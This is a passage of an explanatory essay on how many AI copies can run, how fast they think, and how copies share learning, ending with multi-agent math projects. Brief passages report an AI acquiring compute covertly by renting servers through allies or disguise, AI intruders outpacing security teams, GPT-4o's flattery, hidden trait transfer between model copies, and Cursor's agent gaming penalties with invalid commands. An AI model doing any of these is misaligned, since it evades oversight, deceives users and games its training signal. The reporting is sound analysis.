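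Most of those agents would be working for customers, and a company can't use the same capacity to run copies for its own purposes. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size was growing 3.4 times a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. Anthropic had already cut how much its customers could use at busy times, and the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30% that year. Capacity has since grown faster than 3.4 times a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running agents had grown faster than raw compute, but still much more slowly than Epoch AI's estimate of demand.

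An industry that kept all its chips for its own projects would also give up a lot of revenue. Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute in their estimate serves paying customers, but at current prices even that share would bring in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. The industry might not find that many customers, though, and then idle chips would make extra copies very cheap to run.

Researchers inside the companies also compete for the chips, which they need to train the next model and to run the experiments that come before it. They now use agents as well, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. If an extra copy helps to build a better model, it may be worth more to the company than a customer.

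### Cheaper models and larger ones

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spent the same amount each year could run about 13 times as many copies as the year before, with each copy doing as well on such tests.

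Some prices have fallen much faster than that. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for about 0.04 cents a question, or about 1/750 of the price.

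These falls don't apply to the best model available, because companies keep building larger models that spend more tokens thinking before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while running the leading models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. If a company triples its compute and its new model takes three times as much compute to run as the old one, it can run as many copies as before. If the new model takes eighteen times as much, the company can run only a sixth as many.

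The copies would be better, and that may matter more than their number. But the number of copies and the ability of each may not both grow at the full rate at the same time. The 1.9 billion agents in the memory estimate run on DeepSeek's model, while the 33 to 171 million run on today's most capable models. A company could also use both kinds of model, with a few expensive copies to plan a project and many cheap ones to carry it out. For a simple task such as checking invoices, last year's model may be good enough.

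### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the five largest developers were using in December 2025, in H100 equivalents. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| Developer | Compute in use | Range | Main owner of the chips |
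|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

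Google is in the strongest position. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of which it rents to Anthropic, a main competitor. Anthropic has also agreed to pay another competitor, SpaceXAI, up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of a second. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing faster than the world's chip supply for a few years by taking a larger share of it. After that, their growth would depend on the world building chips faster, and spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

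Several parties therefore decide how many copies of a model run. The developer divides its compute between customers, research and its own agents. The cloud company decides whether to rent to the developer, and on what terms. Governments also have influence, the US government most of all, because 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

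A model cannot control how many copies of it run unless somebody gives it that control or it finds another way to get chips. Karnofsky thinks an AI could get them by earning money and renting servers, either through human allies or by posing as an ordinary customer, since servers can be rented remotely. How easy that would be depends on the number of copies. At one to five agents per chip, a million copies of a top model would need between 200,000 and a million GB300s, and almost any owner would notice a customer renting that many. Five thousand copies of an efficient open model would fit on about ninety GB300s.

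## Measuring how much faster AI can think and act

The estimates of how many copies could run do not measure how fast each one works. "Fast" can mean three different things, and people often confuse them.

Suppose a publisher uses AI to translate a long technical manual. *Serial speed* is how quickly one copy translates each sentence. *Total output* is how many sentences all the copies translate in an hour, and the publisher can raise it by giving each chapter to a different copy. *Time to finish* is how long the publisher waits for a manual that is ready to print, including the two days that the engineer who wrote it takes to answer questions about ambiguous terms. Extra copies do little for a job in which every step depends on the one before, such as a long calculation, and neither extra copies nor faster ones make the engineer answer sooner.

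A model can be ahead on one measure and behind on another. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Anthropic's model writes 103 tokens a second and needs 44.1 minutes for each task in the firm's main set of tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* puts a slightly older OpenAI model at only 45 tokens a second, yet that model finishes in 19.2 minutes. Fable writes more than twice as fast and takes more than twice as long, probably because it writes so much along the way. (It also gets the better score, 65 against 57.)

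### Why the same chips cannot give every copy full speed

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time that a single chip takes to write one token, for short texts, as the longer of two times, one for reading the weights and one for arithmetic:

time per token = max( pN/B, 2Nb/C )

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the bytes the chip can read per second, b the number of requests it serves together, and C the operations it can do per second. As on the rack running Kimi K2.6, the chip reads the weights once for all b requests, so an extra request adds almost no time until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. On an H100 with two bytes per weight, that happens at about 300 requests.

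Measurements of four small models in *SLIM* (2026) follow this pattern fairly well. As the number of simultaneous requests rose towards 512, total output at first grew almost in proportion and then levelled off, while the delay for each request kept growing.

To make one copy faster than a single chip allows, a company has to spread the model over several chips, so that each reads only part of the weights. The chips must then keep exchanging partial results. A language model works through its layers in order, and Erdil counts four exchanges per layer in a typical design, so a model with 80 layers would need 320 exchanges for each token. Each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, so the exchanges alone take at least about 2.2 milliseconds per token, which limits the copy to roughly 460 tokens a second. Exchanges also get slower as more chips take part, so beyond a certain number, adding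 chips makes the copy slower.

Erdil's estimates for GPT-4 show that using more chips per request brings quickly diminishing returns in speed. A setup that balances speed against cost uses 100 H100s to serve 213 requests at 61 tokens a second each. The fastest possible setup, which no sensible company would use, runs a single request on 460 H100s at 106 tokens a second. It uses nearly a thousand times as many chips per request for less than twice the speed.

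Smaller increases in speed are much cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode at up to 2.5 times the usual speed for twice the price, or $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. At the full 2.5 times speed, a customer with a fixed budget could run a fifth as many copies and would get half the total output. For similar services on its Opus models, Anthropic's *Fast mode* says that the model is the same and that the speed-up applies mainly to writing, not to the wait before the first token.

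Different hardware can raise the limit. The chipmaker Cerebras builds processors the size of a silicon wafer, with memory beside the parts that do the arithmetic. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol, running on these chips, could write up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. OpenAI offered the mode only to selected customers at first because it didn't have enough capacity for everyone.

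### Turning tokens into a human comparison

Epoch AI's estimate of human thought, 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, gives a rough way to compare these speeds with a person's:

240,000 ÷ (8 × 3,600 seconds) = about 8.3 tokens a second.

At 103 tokens a second, Fable is about 12 times as fast. The table gives the same ratio for other services, including an open model whose speed VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reported in May.

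| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 45 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 103 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode at 2.5 times that speed | up to 258 | up to 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 90 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 118 |

Models have a bigger advantage in reading than in writing, because they can process all the words of a document at once but must write their answers one step at a time. A model can read a novel within a minute or two, while most people would need the best part of a day.

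These multiples measure how fast the AI produces words, but an employer cares how soon the work is done. The METR tests that Epoch AI used in its 2025 estimate allow a rough comparison with skilled people. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that took a person an hour. At Fable's 103 tokens a second, that would take between 16 minutes and 2.7 hours, so the AI might finish nearly four times as fast as the person or take nearly three times as long. At Ultrafast speed, the same tokens would take 2 to 22 minutes, making the AI 3 to 27 times as fast as the person. These figures leave out any time the AI spends waiting for other software, and newer models may need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5 did.

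AI often needs more words than a person to reach the same result. An AI that produces tokens twelve times as fast as a person may therefore finish the work only slightly faster, or no faster. The "speed" entry in the checklist should be based on finished work, not tokens.

Developers can reduce the time a model takes to finish a task by making it more efficient. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a test of operating ordinary computer programs, the new model took roughly 40 minutes per task and scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took roughly 75 minutes.

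### From nerve cells to a "country of geniuses"

Some claimed speed advantages for machines are far larger than anything in the table. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a nerve cell can fire about 200 times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, or ten million times as fast. If thinking sped up by that much, a machine would write in three seconds a novel that takes a person a year. At 103 tokens a second, a model needs about twenty minutes just to produce a novel's worth of words.

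Comparing a chip's clock speed with a brain cell's firing rate is misleading, because the speed of the parts tells us very little about the speed of the whole. A chip running Fable needs nearly 20 million clock ticks to move the weights and do the arithmetic for each token. The brain makes up for its slow cells by using billions of them together. A person can recognise a friend's face in half a second, which is time for only about a hundred firings in a row.

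The expectation that machines would outpace us is older than Bostrom's book. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), traces the idea of a "speed explosion" to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. It also quotes a short version published in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once AIs as capable as people do the designing, the first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed would be infinite.

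Chalmers acknowledges that the laws of physics would stop this somewhere, and says that Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete. The argument also assumes that only designing takes time, but somebody still has to make the chips. If manufacturing takes up one of the original two years and doesn't speed up, the first doubling takes two years, the second a year and a half, and each later one at least a year. After four years the AIs would be four times as fast as they were at the start. Genewein and colleagues take runaway growth seriously, but they expect such frictions to slow it eventually and say that nobody knows when.

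More recent claims are milder. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects "powerful AI" to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the physical world or other software may slow it down. His figures aren't entirely consistent. Later in the essay he writes that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than people, then gives his "country" of AIs only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. Measured in tokens, today's services already cover most of the 10 to 100 range. How much the physical world would slow AI down is harder to quantify.

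### Amdahl's law and the steps that stay slow

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the basic point about such limits in 1967. If a share p of a job runs s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of a job runs 100 times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9. If only half of the job speeds up that much, the factor is about 2, and even infinite speed on that half would not raise it above 2.

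This happens in Ultrafast mode. Cerebras (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol produce legal, financial and engineering documents from GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks. The model wrote up to 14 times as fast as usual but finished the tasks only 5.6 times as fast. It finished difficult exam questions, where writing tokens takes up more of the time, 6.9 times as fast. These are the chipmaker's own results, so they are unlikely to understate the speedup. If the model wrote 14 times as fast throughout the GDPval tasks, Amdahl's formula implies that writing had taken up about 88% of the original time. Even a model that wrote instantly would then have finished less than nine times as fast.

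The share of work that AI can speed up varies widely from job to job. A change to a payroll program might normally take ten hours: six to write the code, two to run the tests, and two for a colleague to check the result. If AI writes the code 100 times as fast, the whole job takes just over four hours, or about 2.5 times as fast. If AI also checks the result 100 times as fast, the job takes about two hours, almost all of it spent running the tests. Software suits AI well because a computer can do nearly every step, and it suits AI even better when there is an older version of the program to check the new one against. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI moved from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

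Faster thinking helps less in laboratory work. If a biologist spends two days planning an experiment and analysing the results, and the cells need eighteen days to grow, doing the biologist's part 100 times as fast makes the whole experiment only 1.1 times as fast.

Speed might not shorten an election campaign at all, because the law usually sets the date. But a candidate with an AI could do far more in the months before the vote. The AI could draft a reply to every attack within a minute, or prepare a different leaflet for each street. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point about Amdahl's law, which assumes that the job stays the same size. People with faster computers usually take on bigger jobs. The biologist could use the eighteen days to plan dozens of other experiments, if the laboratory has room for them.

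### Can the slow steps change?

Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case in *AI as Normal Technology* on steps like these. A better model has little effect on the world until somebody builds it into a product and firms, hospitals and governments change how they work. They argue that this happens at the pace of people and institutions, and even more slowly where mistakes can kill someone. Their best example is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly forty years after the first central power station opened. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor didn't help much, so owners had good reason to hesitate. The large gains came only when they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

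The example also supports their critics, because the factories did eventually change, and production rose enormously. People who expect AI to speed things up a great deal reply that a slow step is often one that nobody has yet had a good reason to remove. A firm might replace the colleague who checks the payroll code with another AI, a biologist might run simulations to find out which experiments to skip, and machines could handle some of the laboratory work. By Amdahl's law, such changes matter more than speeding up the fast steps further. If a company has made 90% of a job 100 times as fast, the whole job is about 9 times as fast. Doubling the speed of that part again barely helps, but cutting the slow part from 10% of the job to 1% makes the whole job about 50 times as fast.

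Speed also creates pressure to remove the slow steps that remain. A one-day wait for a manager's signature hardly matters in a project that lasts a hundred days. Once the rest of the project takes one day, the wait is half the total time, and a competitor that doesn't require the signature will finish twice as fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the steps that depend on biology or public consent, and their critics are probably right about many office procedures. But the forty years that electrification took are weak evidence of how long the redesign will take this time, because electricity couldn't help anyone plan a factory. AI can help plan its own adoption, though it can't make an owner approve the plan. Some steps are also slow on purpose. Courts give both sides time to prepare, and a bank may delay a large transfer so that the customer can report fraud. Speeding up these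 steps would remove some of the protection they provide.

### Acting before anyone can respond

Speed gets a job done sooner. In a conflict, it also lets someone finish acting before the other side responds, even without better ideas. The security expert Schneier (2024) makes this distinction about financial markets, where the trouble with AI traders is that they are faster than people rather than better.

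The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how far prices can move before people have time to react. That afternoon, with American share prices already falling, an investment firm started an automatic program to sell about $4 billion of futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program set its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them within moments, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold even faster. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

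At 2:45 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came forward, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a few minutes, and some briefly sold for a penny. Most prices had recovered by about three o'clock, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

None of these programs was clever, and the one that started the selling followed a simple rule. They did damage because they reacted to each other faster than people could follow. A person can do little in five seconds, so the pause worked only because people had set it up in advance and a machine could trigger it. But nobody gained lasting power from the crash. The exchanges controlled the market, so they could halt trading and later undo the worst of the damage.

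The same reasoning applies to an AI that breaks into a company's computers. Suppose the security team needs an hour to notice the intruder and lock it out. In that hour, a human intruder does an hour's work, an AI that finishes tasks 12 times as fast does a day and a half of work, and one that is 90 times as fast does more than two weeks of work. People who stage coups also rely on speed. They may be no cleverer than the ministers they overthrow, but they try to take control of the ministries and the television station before loyal troops receive any orders.

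The head start matters more when the victim can't reverse what happened. A bank can often recall a fraudulent payment, but a company can't undo the theft of its secrets. Defenders can use fast AI too. OpenAI's engineers already use Ultrafast mode to read logs and suggest fixes while a system is still failing, although the engineers decide what to do. If they take ten minutes to decide, an attacker that doesn't wait for anyone's approval can use that time to continue the attack.

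## Tracing how one copy's learning reaches the others

Running more copies of an AI, or running them faster, doesn't help if they haven't learned the job. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thinks digital systems have a further advantage over people because they can pool what they learn, while people have to explain it to each other.

### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) describes a trade-off between digital and analogue learning machines. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precisely made chips, but any suitable computer can run exactly the same model, so the model survives when a computer breaks. An analogue machine could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware, much as a brain does, but its knowledge would work only on that hardware and would be lost when it failed.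 A newer machine could learn by imitating the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

People are limited to the analogue arrangement. A surgeon can't give a trainee the connections between her nerve cells, and they would be useless in another brain anyway. She has to demonstrate and explain, and the trainee's brain has to form its own connections for doing the same thing.

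In a July 2025 conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits. The abstract of a lecture he gave a month earlier, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes digital systems as "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information. His figures give a ratio of at least ten billion, so "millions" here loosely means "vastly".

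Hinton made the same case in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him as saying that each copy works out how its weights should change, and then all the copies change their weights by the average.

### A trillion weights in eighty seconds

Suppose a model has 10^12 weights of one byte each, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, the file takes

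8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^11 = 80 seconds.

Speech is much slower. The linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that they all convey about 39 bits a second, which fits Hinton's 100 bits for a short sentence. Speaking as many bits as the file contains would take

8 × 10^12 ÷ 39 = about 2 × 10^11 seconds,

or roughly 6,500 years without a break.

The comparison counts bits correctly but is misleading about knowledge. A file of a trillion random numbers would also take 80 seconds to send, and would teach the receiver nothing. The AI researchers Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small language models on invented facts and estimated in 2024 that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate our model could hold at most 2 × 10^12 bits of facts, which a person could recite in 1,600 years. A listener who already knows the subject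 needs far fewer bits. If one electrician tells another that the neutral wire is loose, those few words convey the fault, the danger and the repair.

Hinton's figure of trillions of bits also overstates how much new information is shared. Suppose one copy reads a million tokens of text, about four megabytes, and uses it to update all trillion of its weights. All the new information in those updates came from the text. Sending the text to another copy would take about 250,000 times fewer bits than sending the updates, but the second copy would have to learn from it itself. Sharing updates therefore helps mainly because the second copy doesn't have to repeat the learning, whereas a person who is emailed a whole library in a minute still has to read it.

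### Averaging during training

Hinton's description fits the way companies train large models. At the start, many groups of chips hold identical weights. Each group receives a different batch of text, predicts the next token over and over, and calculates a gradient, a list showing how a small change in each weight would affect its errors. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change:

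new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here g₁ to g_K are the gradients from K groups, and η sets the size of the step. Every group then has identical weights again and takes the next batch.

Apart from rounding, averaging the gradients produces the same update that a single machine would make if it read all K batches before changing its weights. A thousand copies training this way are therefore better thought of as one learner reading a thousand batches at once than as a thousand learners sharing what they have learned. This is how a model gets through trillions of tokens in a few months, and Hinton gives it as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

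A step usually takes seconds, and the chips need very fast connections. Speed matters less if the copies exchange results less often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that eight groups of machines could each train a small language model for 500 steps between exchanges and do about as well as machines that exchanged results at every step.

Averaging gradients can pass on skills that nobody could put into words, but it doesn't record which copy learned what. If one copy in a thousand reads about a rare disease, its gradient counts for only a thousandth of that step. If copies learn opposite lessons, their updates may partly cancel out. Adding copies also brings diminishing returns, because beyond a certain batch size, most of their gradients point in a direction the others have already found.

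### Training once and replacing every copy

After the main training, a developer can teach a model a new skill by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose an insurance company wants its copies to handle flood claims. The developer collects examples, perhaps from work that earlier copies did, and removes the bad ones. It trains one version on the rest, tests it, and loads the new weights onto the servers, so that every new session starts with the skill.

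Delivering an update to the other copies is the easy part. Sending the trillion-weight model to a server takes those 80 seconds, and often the developer doesn't need to send the whole model. A method called LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, this reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. Collecting the examples, training the model and testing it can still take days or months.

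The developer can also try many versions and keep only the best, which a school can't do with its pupils. Sotala imagined a digital mind making thousands or even millions of copies of itself, testing a different modification on each, and deleting the ones that got worse.

Replacing a model with a new version spreads faults as efficiently as skills. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. A ministry that hired one person with this fault could still rely on its other staff.

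Some of what passes between copies may be invisible to the people training them. In a 2025 study, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the lists, which did not mention owls. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and about 60% of the time afterwards. The effect generally did not appear when the two models had different origins, so it seems to depend on the shared weights that make Hinton's kind of sharing possible.

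### Notes, tools and stored memories

Copies can also share what they learn without changing their weights. One of the insurance company's agents might discover that a certain surveyor always leaves out the basement and write this in a shared file, where another agent could read it a minute later. The company could also let the agents share programs they have written, so that others can use them without working out how to write them.

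In 2025 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University gave GPT-4o a notebook that it could update from one problem to the next. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, its success rate rose from about 10% to 99%. It had found a short program that solved the puzzles and kept reusing it. Smaller models gained much less, partly because they had fewer good solutions to write down.

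Human organisations also remember things this way, and the knowledge passes through language, as Hinton says human knowledge must. Copies have the advantage of reading far faster than people. But a note contains only what its writer noticed and managed to express, and every copy that uses it has to read it again, which takes up tokens and working memory. A false note can also mislead every agent that trusts the file.

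A company can copy a model's working memory without putting it into words by copying the KV cache of a session already under way. This is a limited form of the lossless replication that Genewein and colleagues describe. On Kimi K2.6, 80,000 tokens of text take up about 2.8 gigabytes of cache, which would cross the same link in under a quarter of a second. Once one copy has read a long case file, the company can start a hundred more from that point without any of them having to read it. But all the copies need the same weights, and nobody can simply average the caches of two copies that have read different files.

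### Why "instantly" is the wrong word

Digital Watch summarises Hinton as saying that AI systems can share knowledge "instantaneously", but the process he goes on to describe is training. In ordinary use, a language model's weights stay fixed while it processes text, which Workday, a business software company, describes as a constraint of the standard design.

Suppose the baker's agent spends a week learning which flour mills inflate their first offer. That information isn't available to the butcher's copy, or to the baker's own agent in a new session unless she saved notes. The lesson reaches other copies only if somebody stores it where they can read it or trains it into the next version. The large AI companies also promise that, by default, they won't train on business customers' data, so many of the most useful lessons never leave the firm where a copy learned them.

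Developers can't pool the weights of models with different origins. The millionth weight in Anthropic's model has no particular connection to the millionth weight in OpenAI's, so averaging the two models' weights wouldn't produce anything useful. The same problem can arise between two networks with the same design. In 2017 Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Averaging two networks that had started from the same random weights produced a network better than either, but averaging two that had started from different weights produced one much worse than both.

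One model can still learn from another by imitating its outputs, which is much closer to ordinary teaching. This often works well, but a model that only watches can learn less than one that acts. In 2021, Georg Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of networks with the same design to play Atari video games. Both networks learned from the same recorded play, but only one had chosen the moves. In most games the other did far worse. A network that chooses the moves will soon try a bad move it has overrated and see the result, but the passive network couldn't test its mistakes this way, so it didn't correct them.

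### Learning on the job

Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means that a model keeps learning for as long as it is in use, without losing what it learned before. The main obstacle is that many skills depend on the same weights, so changing the weights for one skill can damage others. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured how much a small language model forgot when it was taught new facts. They retested it on general-knowledge questions it had previously been able to answer. After ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, its score fell by 89%. With LoRA it fell by 71%. With their own method, which changed only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts, it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. That is a large improvement, but if each round of training caused a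 similar loss, the model would soon have little general knowledge left. Developers can also limit forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, though this takes more compute.

Models can do some of the teaching themselves. In June 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. When asked questions without seeing the passage again, the model scored 33.5% after training on the passage alone, hardly better than with no training, and 47% after training on the notes. Writing and testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

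Another approach changes some of a model's weights while it reads. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues reported in December 2025 that a model of this kind handled 128,000 tokens of text 2.7 times as fast as a standard one, because it compressed what it read into its weights instead of repeatedly looking back at all of it. It was much worse than the standard model at recalling exact details from the text, a weakness people also have after reading a long book.

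The fastest learning from real use comes from companies that have shortened the cycle of training and replacing their models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. In September 2025 the company said it could release a new version and collect enough data for the next one within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. In March 2026 Cursor reported a similar cycle of about five hours for its coding agent. Because Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, the agent learned to avoid penalties by issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

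Five hours is very fast for an entire workforce to learn something, and it shows that AI doesn't have to learn only once a year. But Cursor's system depends on millions of quick decisions by users to accept or reject edits, which are easy to learn from and concern only one kind of work. A finance ministry might wait three years to find out whether a tax reform was a good idea, and its economists would still disagree about the answer.

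It isn't clear how much models need this ability. When Patel interviewed Amodei early in 2026, Patel gave the example of a video editor, who needs about six months to learn a client's tastes. Amodei doubted that models have to learn in the same way, and said that what they learn from the text in front of them falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. He is probably right about jobs where the important information is already written down, as it is in much of programming. Patel's objection is stronger for work that depends on taste, which is harder to write down.

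If copies do learn to change their own weights on the job, sharing becomes harder in one respect, because the copies are no longer identical. They would also need more memory. If each of the 870 short sessions on the rack running Kimi K2.6 had its own full set of weights, the weights alone would take up 435,000 gigabytes. Small add-ons in the style of LoRA would need much less, and a developer could average them from time to time, so a lesson would reach the other copies at the next averaging.

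### Who decides what the copies inherit

When the finance ministry's chief economist retires, most of what she knows goes with her. Once a model has learned to analyse a budget, every department with the computers to run it can use that skill, and can still use it in fifty years if somebody keeps the file. Hinton is right on this point, and comparing AI to human advisers does not weaken it. The copies may still lack whatever she knew that nobody recorded, such as which regional tax office will quietly ignore an instruction.

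An adviser can choose what to teach and to whom. The Hōjō and Carolingian families kept power for generations partly because fathers could prepare their own heirs. A model has no such control over its successor, because the developer chooses the training examples, decides when to train and which version to release, and can withdraw a model altogether. What a model learns can survive the loss of any single computer, but people decide whether other copies receive it, and they may have reasons to leave it out.

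That control is weaker outside the developer's own servers. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it and share the result. The developer also has less control over shared notes, because the customer usually decides where its agents can write, and agents that share a file can leave each other lessons that nobody has checked. A company that reviews every change to a model's weights but never reads these notes will miss some of what its copies learn.

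## Judging whether many copies work as a team

A thousand fast, well-trained copies may achieve little more than one if they duplicate each other's work or all make the same mistake. In the shipping example, duplication and contradiction wasted half of the usable output, but that figure was invented. Three mathematics projects from 2026 give a better idea of what large teams can do when things go well.

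### Three projects in mathematics

All three projects ended with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

The largest was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can ever break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. A smooth outside force acting on a fluid that starts at rest can make the speeds in the equations grow without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents, running a model that OpenAI had not released, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. If all 10,000 worked throughout, each wrote 41 tokens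 a second and sent a message about every twenty minutes.

People made several important decisions. OpenAI's researchers told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem, about a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, moved agents to it from other famous problems, and showed them the solution to the easier problem. Later they used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the mathematicians' direction.

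According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

Credit for the result is disputed. OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, a rumour about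 human mathematicians prompted the attempt.

Anthropic's project was to check Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Human experts took months to verify the 129-page proof, and mathematicians expected a Lean version to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents wrote one in 11 days, proving 29,500 smaller theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to do next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote none of the mathematics, and that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line goal. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort to formalize the theorem in Lean, compiled the agents' proof himself and ran the standard checker, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

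In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, written by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. These agents had more human help than Anthropic's. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and publish the plan they gave the agents at the start.

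In November, Anthropic attempted the Fermat proof again with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the earlier proof. But they began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from that proof, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra agents helped.

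| Project | Agents | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
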